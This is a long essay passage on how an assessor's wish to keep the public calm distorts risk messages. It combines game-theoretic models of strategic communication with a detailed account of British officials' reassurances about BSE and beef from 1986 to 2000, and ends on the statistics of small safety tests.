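| Body always says "calm", testers expose 62.5% of dangers | 20% | 25 | 15 | 100 |
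| Body always says "calm", testers expose 80% of dangers | 12% | 32 | 8 | 72 |
| Body is honest in every case | 0% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Testers who only just reach 62.5% make the official message believable but leave the public no better off. The public gains only when testers exceed that figure, so anyone who pays for an outside check should aim well above the level at which people begin to relax.

### Why "low" becomes the widest grade

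A body that wants calm whatever the facts is an extreme case. Most assessors would probably like people to worry slightly less than the facts warrant, but would hate to see them ignore a disaster. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this sort of partial conflict and showed that the sender divides the range of possible findings into bands and in effect reports only which band the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such outcomes exist and published a corrected proof, so the theorem stands.

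Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) work through a simple case. The true risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. People want their belief to match the true risk, while the body wants their belief to be lower by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between people's belief and what that side wants it to be, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Let the bias be 0.05.

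Even this small bias stops the body from credibly reporting exact figures. If people took the figures at face value, the body would report 0.45 for a risk of 0.50. People would learn to add 0.05, the body would subtract more to compensate, and the figures would soon be uninformative. Broad grades can still be credible, because reporting a lower grade would reduce people's estimate of the risk by more than the body wants.

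The cut-offs between grades follow from one condition. When the risk lies exactly on a boundary, the body has to be indifferent between the two grades, or else it would prefer to put the boundary somewhere else. People who hear a grade believe that the risk is at its midpoint. The body wants their belief to be 0.05 below the boundary, so that point has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. This works only if the upper grade is narrower than the lower one by four times the bias:

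width of upper grade = width of lower grade − 4 × 0.05

Three grades therefore have widths of w, w − 0.2 and w − 0.4. These add up to 1, so w is about 0.53 and the cut-offs are near 0.53 and 0.87. With four grades, the top one would need a negative width, so there can be at most three.

"Low" now covers more than half of the scale and "high" only about an eighth. People who hear "low" believe the risk is about 0.27, even when the body knows it is 0.50. They believe it is 0.70 after the middle grade and 0.93 after "high". Nobody has lied, and people are right on average about each grade, but a warning is much more precise than a reassurance.

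The grades become coarser quickly as the bias grows. The body can use seven grades at a bias of 0.01 but only two at 0.10, where "low" covers risks up to 0.70. At 0.25 it cannot say anything useful. These are the best outcomes the model allows, and there is always another in which the body talks at random and everyone ignores it.

In this model, a ministry can't fix the problem by publishing definitions of its grades, because the words have no fixed meaning. Dean remarks that the sender could just as well use the names of football teams. If "low" officially means a risk below 0.33 but nobody can check, the ministry will still use it for a risk of 0.50, and people will learn to read it that way.

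Extra knowledge on the listener's side doesn't always help either. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the listener independent information about the risk and found that the expert's message might become less informative. One reason may be that a misleading grade does less damage when the listener can partly correct it, so the expert has less reason to avoid sending one. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* covers a wider set of models, including some where better outside information or more advisers leave the listener worse off. The outside testers in the hazard example could only help, because the body's own message was already worthless.

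### Sparing people's feelings

Officials may want the public to be calm out of kindness rather than for their own convenience. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much a policy maker should tell a citizen whose wellbeing depends directly on what the citizen believes. Someone who expects a disaster suffers beforehand, whether or not it happens. Kőszegi (2006), in *Emotional Agency*, extended their model to cases where somebody also has to act on the information. The adviser in this version wants only what is best for the listener, including how the listener feels now.

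An assessor with good intentions can still be hard to believe. Consider a doctor who must recommend either aggressive treatment for a cancer, which makes sense if there is reasonable hope, or palliative care. In a borderline case the two are about equally good for the patient's health, but recommending treatment also gives the patient hope, so the doctor recommends it. The doctor then does the same in somewhat worse cases. Patients who understand this draw less hope from a recommendation of treatment. They also take a recommendation of palliative care harder, because doctors now give it only in the bleakest cases.

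On average, patients' hopes have to match their real prospects, so the doctor cannot make patients more hopeful overall by choosing kinder advice, but can make them less hopeful by giving them the wrong treatment. Kőszegi calls strong feelings self-defeating for this reason. The more a patient's emotions matter, the worse the advice becomes, and the worse patients feel on average.

The distortion shrinks when a mistake would do great harm, because the adviser then cares mostly about choosing the right action. It can disappear when the finding doesn't affect how well things will turn out. During a power cut, for example, people may expect engineers to restore the supply soon whatever the cause, so officials have no reason to distort the explanation. The distortion is probably worst for hazards that are serious but not obviously catastrophic, and for which precautions are a clear sign of bad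 news.

Kőszegi applies this reasoning to the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced after the September 2001 attacks. An informative warning would have frightened people, so officials would have issued it too rarely. The Department of Homeland Security instead kept the alert level high even when it had little sign of danger, and in the model such a fixed policy can be better than letting officials judge each case. The explanation is ingenious, but officials who feared blame for a missed attack would also have kept the level high.

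Much also depends on whether the adviser can prove a finding, for example by showing a test result. If everyone knows that the adviser has the result, silence gives the game away. People assume that no news is bad news, and the adviser may as well reveal everything. This breaks down when the adviser might really not know. Suppose the body in the hazard example has tested half of its cases, publishes the safe results and hides the dangerous ones. People then hear nothing in all the dangerous cases and in half of the safe ones:

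(1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57

Silence raises their belief to 57%, whereas learning the truth would have raised it to 100%. If they had known that the body had tested every case, they would have inferred the truth from its silence. So a body that wants to hide bad results has a reason not to reveal which tests it has run.

When the listener must also choose how to act, the adviser can end up revealing good news and very bad news but hiding middling news. It reveals the very bad news because the listener would otherwise make a disastrous mistake. A body that behaved like this would have a reassuring record in emergencies, but we could learn little from that record about how it handled findings that were merely worrying.

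### This week's poll

The body's staff must also divide their working hours between calming the public and assessing risk accurately. A minister can read a poll on public concern every week but may wait years to learn whether a risk estimate was right. For rare hazards, nobody may ever know. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs that combine a task the employer can measure with one the employer cannot.

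Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher is also supposed to encourage curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. People divide their effort so that the last hour on each task is equally rewarding. If an hour of test preparation earns a bonus and an hour of encouraging curiosity earns nothing, the teacher shifts time to test preparation. If the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes, the teacher shifts all of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed test answers to pupils to get a better performance rating.

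A larger bonus makes this worse, and the employer often cannot add one for the neglected task because there is nothing to measure. The best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the other task is easy to measure accurately. This assumes, generously but reasonably, that people will do some work without a bonus and will do whichever tasks the employer asks.

The heads of a public body seldom earn a bonus for soothing the public, but a minister can reward them with promotion, access or a larger budget. If those rewards depend on polls of public calm, an analyst who spends a month checking a doubtful result has nothing to show the minister, unlike a colleague who spends it on a cheerful campaign. The quality of assessments can therefore fall even if no one orders softer ones.

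Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This is an argument for making someone other than the assessors responsible for the poll, but it assumes that the employer values accuracy. A minister who cares only about the poll already gets what he or she wants when the assessors are responsible for both.

### A body that needs alarm

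The same models apply to a body whose budget grows with public fear. Britain's AI institute began with a mild incentive of this kind, because the government made its later funding depend on a continued need for the money.

In the hazard example, such a body doesn't need to persuade anyone, because people start at 40% and already take precautions. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender cannot gain from persuasion if the listener would do what the sender wants anyway. The body can sound the alarm every time, or avoid any study that might show a hazard to be harmless. Either way, people learn nothing and take precautions in all 100 cases. They are as badly off as with the body that always said "calm", but this body gets what it wants.

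It has to work harder if people start out relaxed. Suppose they think that only 10% of cases are dangerous, so that without further information they take no precautions. A body that can bind itself to a rule will sound the alarm in all 10 dangerous cases and in 40 of the 90 safe ones:

(1 × 0.1) ÷ (1 × 0.1 + 0.444 × 0.9) = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2

When missing a danger is much worse than preparing for nothing, an assessor who wants alarm can be wrong far more often than one who wants calm before people stop listening. People still have reason to act on alarms when four out of five are false, but they would have reason to ignore a body that wants calm if more than one in five of its messages were false.

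The grades from Crawford and Sobel's model reverse for a body that wants people to believe the risk is 0.05 higher than it is. There are still three grades, but "high" is now the widest, starting at about 0.47, so the body's warnings are vaguer than its reassurances.

Alarmists may also find it easier to protect their reputations. Camara and Dupuis, in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, point out that a prediction often affects how much the public later learns about the outcome, which lets experts influence whether anyone can judge them. If people heed a false alarm and no accident follows, the body can credit the precautions, whereas a false reassurance is harder to explain away once there are casualties.

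Many bodies have some reason to calm people and some reason to alarm them, and outsiders may not know which is stronger. Mezzetti (2020) studied experts who can withhold facts but cannot invent them. If listeners are unsure which way the expert leans, some experts can get exactly the outcome they want, because sceptical listeners don't know in which direction to correct for the bias.

### Real listeners and real staff

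The people in these models know the sender's motives and calculate without error. Real people do neither reliably. How much they discount an official message makes a large difference to the result, and is a question for experiments. If everyone in the hazard example took the constant calm message at face value, they would never take precautions and would meet all 40 hazards unprotected, for a total loss of 200. The body would get all the calm it wanted, so its wish for calm would no longer be self-defeating, but the people who trusted it would be worse off than if it didn't exist.

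Kőszegi is less pessimistic about trusting listeners. They still get slanted advice and have worse physical outcomes, but they are better off overall than sceptical listeners because they enjoy their false hopes. This conclusion assumes that enjoying a false hope counts as a benefit and that the adviser has the listener's interests at heart.

The example also treats each message as the first that people have heard from the body. Suppose instead that they are unsure whether it is honest or always says "calm". By the same calculation as for the outside testers, they will act on a calm message only if they are at least 62.5% sure that the body is honest. If they are only 50% sure, they still see a 25% chance of danger after a calm message, and they take precautions.

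Now let an honest body overlook one danger in ten, and let people start out 80% sure that it is honest. A calm message lowers their belief in danger to about 16%, so they relax. If the danger then turns out to be real, their trust falls sharply:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.29

Correct reassurances do nothing to rebuild trust in an assessor, because a dishonest body that always reassures the public would have given them too. In this setting only a warning can rebuild trust, since the dishonest body never gives one. A body that wants people to believe its good news therefore has a selfish reason to publish bad news when it has some.

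This works only if people eventually find out what was true. It may work well for food poisoning, where cases turn up within days, and much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even where outcomes are visible, wanting a good reputation can distort what an expert reports. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who has no stake in the decision and wants only to look accurate. Such an expert typically does not want to report exactly what they have seen, and can credibly pass on only part of it. For instance, a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a mistake, so an expert who gets one may be tempted to report something closer to what everybody already thinks.

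*Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2011) adds a conflict of interest to this sort of model. Beyond a certain point, a better reputation makes truthful reporting harder to sustain, because people follow a respected expert more readily, so the expert gains more by misleading them. A prestigious institute with a duty to reassure the public may therefore need closer watching than a little-known one.

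Professional norms are a better reason to doubt the bleakest results. Cheap-talk models assume that people lose nothing by making a false statement, but many scientists would find it painful to sign one, and some would resign first. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for lying to the standard model. Even imperfect norms can make a calm message believable. In the hazard example, the public can believe one if it knows that staff would block it in at least 62.5% of dangerous cases. The regulatory staff of the US Atomic Energy Commission showed some of this independence in 1971, when they tightened the rules after a failed cooling test that their employer was trying to keep quiet.

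Norms against lying give less protection when an assessor can reassure the public without lying. A scientist who would refuse to sign a false statement might still agree to use a less sensitive test, or to rate a risk "low" when it barely qualifies.

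## British beef and BSE, 1986 to 2000

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It belongs to a small family of diseases in which the prion protein, which healthy animals also have, changes shape and builds up inside cells, and microscopic holes appear in the brain. The family includes scrapie, which farmers have known in sheep for about 250 years, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal dementia in people. These diseases incubate for years or decades, so an official who declares an exposure harmless may not find out until much later whether that was right.

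Pathologists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory identified BSE in late 1986. It had spread through cattle feed containing meat and bone meal, a cheap protein supplement that rendering plants made from carcasses, including those of other cattle. People later caught the disease, most probably from beef products that contained brain or spinal cord. Most early victims of the human form, variant CJD, were young.

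The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) led the response to BSE. It looked after the farming and food industries and shared responsibility for safe food with the Department of Health, so its ministers answered to Parliament for both the beef trade and the safety of people who ate beef. MAFF also employed the state vets who investigated the disease.

In December 1997 a new government announced a public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. Its terms of reference required the three members to judge the official response up to 20 March 1996, "taking into account the state of knowledge at the time" (BSE Inquiry, 2000). Their report of October 2000 fills 16 volumes. They also released the witness statements and transcripts, so the record is fuller than for most episodes of official reassurance.

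### The embargo of 1987

In December 1986 the laboratory's head pathologist marked his first minute about BSE "Confidential". The next year a member of the State Veterinary Service wrote up his findings in a letter to the Veterinary Record, the profession's journal. The assistant chief veterinary officer cleared the letter, then stopped it. A review of the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books quotes the explanation that the chief veterinary officer and the laboratory's director had discussed the matter, and that no account should appear "at this stage" because of "possible effects on exports and the political implications". Staff who investigated disease on farms also had orders not to discuss BSE with scientists at research institutes and universities.

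The letter gives no scientific reason for the delay, such as a need to check the findings. But it doesn't mention frightened shoppers, and exports were a normal concern for a ministry that promoted farming. The letter is strong evidence that officials held back a finding for non-scientific reasons, but much weaker evidence that they did so to keep the public calm.

The embargo was fairly short, and the Veterinary Record published the first scientific description of BSE at the end of October 1987. The months of delay still mattered, because vets who have never heard of a disease are unlikely to report it. Staff also could not consult outside scientists, including some of the few people in the country who understood scrapie.

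### A "remote" risk

Epidemiologists soon traced the spread of the disease to meat and bone meal, and from 18 July 1988 the government banned feeding ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister who later presented the inquiry's findings to the House of Commons, said in a debate (Hansard, 2001) that ministers had known since 24 February 1988 that civil servants worried the disease might also endanger people, and had not told the public.

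In 1988 the government set up a working party to advise it under Sir Richard Southwood, professor of zoology at Oxford, and deliberately left out anyone who had worked on the family of diseases that includes BSE. Southwood told the BSE Inquiry that the members wanted to avoid people involved in the controversy over the nature of the infectious agent. The wish for neutrality was understandable, but it meant excluding Alan Dickinson, whose long experiments on scrapie in mice underlay most later work in the field. The inquiry thought that a scientific committee should include experts in the subject it advises on.

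Southwood also testified that he had felt pressure over money. He said that before the group started, Sir Derek Andrews, MAFF's most senior official, had said he hoped its recommendations "would not lead to any increase in public expenditure". According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998), Andrews disputed this and wrote to the inquiry that no record would support that interpretation.

The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk to people "appeared remote". It reasoned that BSE was probably scrapie that had reached cattle through their feed, and that BSE was probably harmless to people because they had eaten sheep with scrapie for at least two centuries without any sign of harm. Nobody had tested the hypothesis that BSE came from scrapie. Even if it was right, the inference that BSE was harmless to people was doubtful, as the microbiologists Richard Lacey and Stephen Dealler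 of Leeds University later argued, because an agent that had crossed so efficiently from one species to another might do so again.

The working party knew that its evidence was thin and called further research essential. It wrote that if it had judged the likelihoods wrongly, "the implications would be extremely serious". It presented its opinion as tentative, and it would be unfair to call that opinion over-reassurance merely because it turned out to be wrong.

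Manufacturers used cattle products to make some vaccines, and the group feared that an injection might pass BSE to people. Southwood admitted to the inquiry that the report had played down this threat. According to Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999), the group had worried that a stronger warning would frighten parents away from established vaccination programmes and cause unnecessary deaths.

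Southwood made this admission ten years later, but he had little reason to invent something that reflected badly on him. His admission is the clearest sign in the case that fear of public alarm changed the wording of a risk assessment. The motive was humane, and the judgement may have been right, since unvaccinated children die of measles and nobody knew whether any vaccine carried BSE. Warning the manufacturers privately would have avoided the dilemma, but witnesses or lawyers at the inquiry claimed that the Department of Health had failed to tell the industry about the scientists' concerns.

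There is no similar admission about the main conclusion on beef. But the inquiry found that advisory committees had repeatedly watered down their risk assessments for fear of alarming the public, as The Independent reported when the findings came out. The inquiry recommended that a committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for this reason.

### What Parliament heard

On 16 February 1989, a junior agriculture minister, Donald Thompson, told the Commons there was "no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans" (Hansard, 1989). In the same answers, he said ministers had just received the Southwood report and would publish it soon.

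The statement was true, but it gave people almost no information. BSE had been known for little more than two years, and a human case might take ten or more to appear, so Thompson could have given the same answer whether BSE was harmless or lethal to people.

A fuller ministerial answer on 10 March, also in Hansard (1989), passed on the working party's view that the risk appeared remote and added that it was "therefore most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". The answer included the warning about what would follow if the assessment was wrong, but changed "extremely serious" to "serious". This does not prove an intent to play down the risk, as a civil servant may simply have been summarising. Most people who quoted the report in later years left out the warning. The inquiry found that, up to 1996, they cited the report as if it had demonstrated with scientific certainty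 that the risk was remote.

This happened without anyone misquoting the working party, which had used the word "remote". But readers had to go back to the original report to learn how little evidence supported the word, and by the early 1990s there was new evidence, from other species, that the working party had never seen.

### The offal ban and the people who enforced it

The infection concentrates in certain tissues, above all the brain and spinal cord. The Southwood group had suggested keeping some of these offals out of baby food, but it is hard to see why tissue too risky for a baby would be safe for a five-year-old. In November 1989 the government went further than its advisers and banned the specified offals from all human food, which was probably the most important step anyone took to protect people from BSE.

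Ministers presented the offal regulations as an extra precaution, largely to reassure the public. In June, while the regulations were being prepared, an answer in Hansard (1989) described the suggestion about baby food as a matter of "extreme prudence". It added that manufacturers did not use these offals anyway, and that the rules would provide "even more reassurance to the public".

The measure was hard to carry out because slaughterhouse workers had to remove the whole spinal cord from every carcass, quickly and all day, and inspectors had to reject any carcass on which a piece remained. People do such work carefully when they believe a mistake could kill someone, but these workers had heard that the measure was a precaution against a risk that hardly existed. In 1995, inspectors making unannounced visits found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that others had passed as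 fit to eat. Some plants also used machines to strip the last scraps of meat from backbones, which could carry bits of cord into cheap products. The government did not ban this practice for cattle backbones until December 1995.

The inquiry took the same view of the cause. The key conclusions of the BSE Inquiry's *Volume 1 Findings and Conclusions* (2000) state that the government had not told the public of a possible risk to humans, nor "those whose job it was to implement and enforce the precautionary measures". The belief that BSE did not threaten human life had made enforcement less rigorous. Brown told the Commons that a political desire for deregulation had made the problem worse. The government's reassurances therefore weakened the precautions even before anyone knew that BSE could kill people. Beef was safe only if slaughterhouses applied those precautions properly, and ministers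 gave them less reason to do so by assuring everyone that it was safe.

In November 1989 someone suggested that pupils shouldn't dissect cows' eyeballs in school biology lessons, since the eye is an extension of the brain. Scotland's education department advised schools against it within three months. Officials in England argued that it would be inconsistent to forbid pupils to cut up something that shops could still legally sell as food. They drafted advice in August 1990, and again in January 1991 and February 1992, before issuing it in December 1992. The inquiry blamed the delay on the wish to keep the public calm and on the civil service habit of polishing documents. It also noted that the delay made officials more reluctant to issue the guidance, presumably because a late warning invites people to ask why it wasn't given earlier.

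### Beef for everyone

In May 1990 vets diagnosed a BSE-like disease in a domestic cat, and tests later confirmed that it was BSE. The agent had now infected an animal less like a sheep than a cow is. The news alarmed many people, and some schools took beef off the menu.

The government answered within days. Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, said publicly that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his young daughter Cordelia a beefburger in front of television cameras, but she refused it because it was too hot.

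Viewers could discount what Gummer did because he was a politician promoting a product, but Acheson was a doctor whose post existed to protect public health. The inquiry criticised both Acheson and his successor, Kenneth Calman, for giving the impression that beef carried no risk. Such reassurance was true only if all the controls were working as intended, and the chief medical officers of England and Scotland had not mentioned this condition. In his summary for the Commons, Brown said ministers had gone beyond their officials' advice and should have stressed the protective measures instead of implying that BSE posed no risk to people.

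Specialists outside the main departments questioned the official position on BSE. Northern Ireland's chief veterinary research officer doubted that BSE was scrapie in cattle and said so at European scientific meetings. In Wales, the chief medical officer, Deirdre Hine, and her colleagues objected to the Department of Health's categorical statements that beef was safe. A medical officer at the department replied that there was no particular Welsh "angle" and expressed surprise that they put so much effort into challenging more senior colleagues who had access to "the real experts in the field".

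Lacey took his case to newspapers and television because he thought official channels useless. A Commons committee disparaged him in 1990. The inquiry later found him and Dealler to be serious scientists with real concerns. Some of what they had said was speculative, some extreme and some wrong, but much of it had held up. MAFF had not welcomed the public worry that Lacey stirred up, but the inquiry thought, with hindsight, that the worry had done good.

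### SEAC speaks for beef

From 1990 the government took its scientific advice on BSE from a standing body, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC). Unlike Southwood's group, it included experts on these diseases. MAFF and the Department of Health came to rely on it so heavily that, in the inquiry's judgement, they virtually let it make policy. But they did not always give it the facts it needed. Brown told Parliament that advisers had sometimes lacked complete information about how slaughterhouses were applying the rules.

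Public worry returned in late 1995 after several young people and farmers fell ill with CJD. In early December a prominent retired brain pathologist said on the radio that he no longer ate beefburgers. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told a television interviewer that there was "no conceivable risk". This was over-reassurance. The Southwood group had described the risk in print in 1989, the government had banned several foods because of it, and inspectors had found the pieces of spinal cord only weeks earlier.

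At a meeting on 7 December, MAFF's ministers and officials agreed that SEAC should help them "get the message across that beef was safe", in the inquiry's words (quoted in *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, The Lancet). They invited SEAC's chairman, John Pattison, to write to a newspaper, and his letter became the basis of a press conference a week later. In the letter, he credited the controls and expressed "a high degree of confidence" that people could safely eat the beef on sale.

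Pattison's sentence was more careful than Dorrell's, and nothing suggests he didn't believe it. But ministers had chosen the message before they looked for a credible person to deliver it. A scientific committee is useful to a worried public because it might have reached a different answer, but the ministry had already decided which answer people would hear. The inquiry and The Lancet both thought that SEAC should advise the government and not be seen to support the beef market.

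### 20 March 1996

Doctors at the national CJD surveillance unit in Edinburgh had identified ten patients, all unusually young, with a pattern of brain damage they had not seen before. SEAC concluded that exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban was the most likely explanation, and Dorrell announced this to the Commons on 20 March 1996. The inquiry judged that the scientists had reached this conclusion as early as was reasonably possible, so it appears that nobody withheld the finding.

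That same day Calman recorded a message for the public and ended it by promising to "continue to eat beef" as part of a balanced diet. He may well have been right that the beef then on sale was much safer than before, but few people were receptive.

The government had no plan for the discovery of a human link, because so many of those in charge had hoped and believed that nobody would find one. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week after the announcement and kept the ban for more than three years. Britain also took older cattle out of the food supply and destroyed millions of them. The estimated cost to public funds is around £4 billion, mostly for slaughter and compensation after the announcement. By October 2000, more than 170,000 cattle had died of BSE or been slaughtered because of it, not counting those destroyed as a precaution.

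When the inquiry signed its report, over 80 people had died or were dying of variant CJD. Brown put the number of deaths at 86 in February 2001, and the British total has since reached 178. The feared epidemics of many thousands have not occurred.

BSE caused these deaths, but only an unknown share of them can be due to the reassurance. Many victims were probably infected before the offal ban, and some before anyone had identified the disease. Clare Tomkins, who fell ill in October 1996 and died in 1998, had been a vegetarian since 1985. Candour from ministers in 1990 could not have saved anyone infected before then. It might have helped people who ate contaminated products in the six years between the offal ban and the stricter controls of 1995, but there is no way to count them.

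The damage to trust is easier to attribute. The BSE Inquiry wrote that the public "felt that they had been betrayed" and called confidence in government statements about risk "a further casualty of BSE", though its key conclusions gave no figure for the loss. It also reported that people thought the government had deliberately misled them, but its own findings do not support that belief. Officials had been sincere but far too definite.

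### What the inquiry found about the reassurance

The inquiry concluded that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE" and believed the danger to humans was remote. The government was therefore "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", and the inquiry found that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". These key conclusions are milder and more exact than the sentence journalists and politicians have often quoted from the report, that from 1986 to 1996 "officials and ministers followed an approach whose object was sedation". On its own, that sentence suggests a cover-up.

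In this account, most of the ministers and officials tried to prevent panic because they honestly believed the danger was very unlikely. They held that belief before the campaign began, and it did not arise from a wish to keep people calm.

Officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that BSE would never kill a person, though many of them could see objectively that it might. They acted on the more comfortable view. A campaign that treats every doubt as alarmism tends to preserve such a belief, because it discourages the people who might correct it. The Welsh doctors and the Leeds microbiologists were offering the government evidence against its position, and it treated them mainly as a public relations problem.

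The inquiry attributed more mistakes to specialists than to ministers and other civil servants. It counted 18 by individual medical doctors, 15 by vets and five by scientists, against 17 by other civil servants and four by ministers. Specialists had written more of the cautious drafts and so had more chances to err, but the numbers do not fit well with the view that cynical politicians overruled honest experts. In the 2001 debate, an MP suggested to Brown that senior civil servants had pressed scientists to suppress data, and Brown replied that the inquiry's findings did not support this.

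### Research that began late

Public bodies spent more than £60 million on research into BSE and related diseases between 1987 and 1996, much of it through MAFF. The government's choice of what to study is harder to defend than its willingness to fund research. Almost all of ministers' reassurances rested on the idea that BSE was scrapie in cattle. An obvious test was to feed cattle material from sheep that had scrapie and see whether they developed BSE. The long incubation period meant that this test needed to start early, but it began in 1997, a year after the announcement that BSE had probably killed people.

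Scientists were also late to investigate whether BSE had infected sheep, where farmers might mistake it for scrapie. The reviewer in the London Review of Books blames the "sedative approach" for this. That may be right, but the case is circumstantial, because neither the reviewer nor the key conclusions cite a document in which an official turned down an experiment for fear of its result. Budget cuts could also explain the delay. During the 1980s the government cut and merged its research institutes, and Dickinson took early retirement from the unit with the most expertise on scrapie, which survived largely by chance. Officials who wanted to save money would have made these changes whether or not they cared about keeping the public calm. Of the distortions in the BSE case, this one has the weakest evidence of motive, apart from the 1987 order that kept MAFF's own staff from consulting outside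 scientists.

The delay left lasting uncertainty about the origin of BSE. Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the disease had probably begun with a new prion mutation in cattle, or possibly sheep, in the early 1970s, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (2000). The government then commissioned a second review from Gabriel Horn. In July 2001, fifteen years after the first diagnosis, he reported that ordinary scrapie, the source assumed in the official reassurance, could not be ruled out after all. Adam's *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer* described this finding as overturning a key conclusion of the Phillips inquiry.

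### Hindsight and the price of a panic

In fairness to the officials, they lacked our hindsight. In 1990 no one was known to have caught BSE. The comparison with scrapie was reasonable, and the government had guarded against its being wrong by banning the feed, destroying sick cattle and removing the riskiest tissues from food. The BSE Inquiry called these measures sensible, though not always timely or well enforced, and judged that most of those responsible "emerge with credit". Even its verdict on the reassurance reflects some hindsight, since it wrote that the mistake is "now clear".

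A panic would also have done harm. Tens of thousands of families made their living from cattle, and a frightening announcement in 1996 caused the market to collapse. If BSE had proved harmless to people, a minister who set off such a collapse in 1990 would have ruined farmers for nothing. Nobody could have known at the time whether false alarm or false reassurance was the more likely mistake.

This is a good argument against telling people in 1990 that beef was deadly, but it does little to justify telling them that everyone could eat it safely. Ministers could have said that they thought the risk was small, but that nobody had been able to test this, so they were removing the brain and spinal cord. All of this was in the Southwood report or followed from the offal ban. Some people would have stopped eating beef, though it is uncertain how many, and ministers don't seem to have tried to find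 out. Slaughterhouses would also have known what the rules were for.

The statements of December 1995 were also open to doubt when they were made. By then BSE had infected cats as well as cattle, inspectors had found spinal cord on carcasses, and doctors were seeing CJD in teenagers.

### Farming or calm?

The inquiry found that MAFF had not set out, as a matter of policy, "to lean in favour of the agricultural producers" at consumers' expense, although many people at the time assumed it had. The Independent's *The unhappy legacy of a beef encounter* accepted that the report cleared ministers of cynicism, but asked whether a predisposition towards "their own people" had still affected how Conservative ministers behaved. Such sympathy, unlike a policy, would leave few traces in the files.

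Decisions in which farmers had little at stake help separate the two influences. Beef farmers had no obvious interest in the wording about vaccines, which Southwood's group softened to protect vaccination. Advice on eyeballs in classrooms could not have moved the price of beef much, and the education department spent three years on it. The Department of Health had no duty to promote farming, yet its chief medical officers gave some of the strongest assurances and one of its doctors told the Welsh to stop asking. Much of the government seems to have shared the wish for calm, so the farm lobby alone cannot explain it. One reason, according to the inquiry, was that the chief medical officer had no "secure basis" for acting for the public when doing so would make difficulties for the government.

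Trade matters more at the beginning and the end. The 1987 letter mentions exports first, and in December 1995 MAFF turned to SEAC while the beef market was in trouble. Calming the public was then a way to sell beef, so it may be impossible to say which motive was stronger.

On balance, MAFF's ties to farming best explain the embargo, and the wish to avoid alarm best explains the vaccine wording and most of the categorical statements from 1989 onwards. An honest but poorly tested belief lay behind both. The two causes needed different remedies. The government dealt with the conflict between farmers and consumers in 2000 by moving food safety from MAFF to the new Food Standards Agency. That change would not have prevented Acheson's 1990 statement, because he already worked in a different department.

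## How the wish for calm changes an assessment

Sir Richard Southwood later admitted that his working party on BSE had chosen milder words for its warning about vaccines. Assessors can also make a risk look smaller through choices they make before they write anything, and an inquiry then has no altered wording to find.

The person testing a school's drinking water decides what to look for, and a test for lead won't find bacteria. If the caretaker runs the taps for a few minutes before filling the sample bottles, much of the lead that dissolved overnight goes down the drain. If some classrooms are locked that day, the tester may assume their taps are like the others. Someone also has to choose a limit. Under the long-standing US rule for water suppliers, the limit is 15 parts per billion, and up to a tenth of the sampled taps may exceed it before the supplier has to act.

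Now suppose eight of ten sampled taps have 2 parts per billion of lead, one has 12 and one has 40. The average is 6.8, so the head teacher can truthfully tell parents that the average lead level is less than half the limit, but children who fill their bottles at the worst tap are drinking water with almost three times the limit.

Most risk assessments involve the same five choices: which harms to measure, how hard to look, what to assume where data are missing, where to set the threshold, and how to combine many findings into one verdict. The milder option often has a reasonable argument behind it, and an assessor who wants people to stay calm may find that argument slightly more convincing than they otherwise would. If each choice lowers the estimated risk by 30%, the final estimate is about a sixth of what it would have been (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), even though nobody has lied.

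### Fifty clean trials

Suppose a product harms one user in 100, and a tester tries it 50 times. Each trial has a 99% chance of passing without harm, so the chance that all of them do is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

Suppose a product harms 1% of the people who use it, and a tester runs 50 trials. About 60% of the time, the tester will find no harm. The tester can then truthfully report "We found no harm in 50 trials", but not "The product does no harm", because it would harm about 10,000 of every million people who use it.

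If a system causes harm in 1% of trials, a tester needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no harm in n trials can rule out only harm rates above about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Fifty clean trials rule out only rates above roughly 6%, which is a weak claim about anything that many people use.

An insensitive test has the same effect as a small one. If the tester notices only half of the harms, 50 trials will turn up no harm 78% of the time, and it takes about 600 trials to have a good chance of seeing one.

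A clean result from a weak test is still worth something. Someone who thought at first that the product was equally likely to harm one user in 100 or nobody should revise the chance that it is harmful:

(0.605 × 0.5) ÷ (0.605 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38

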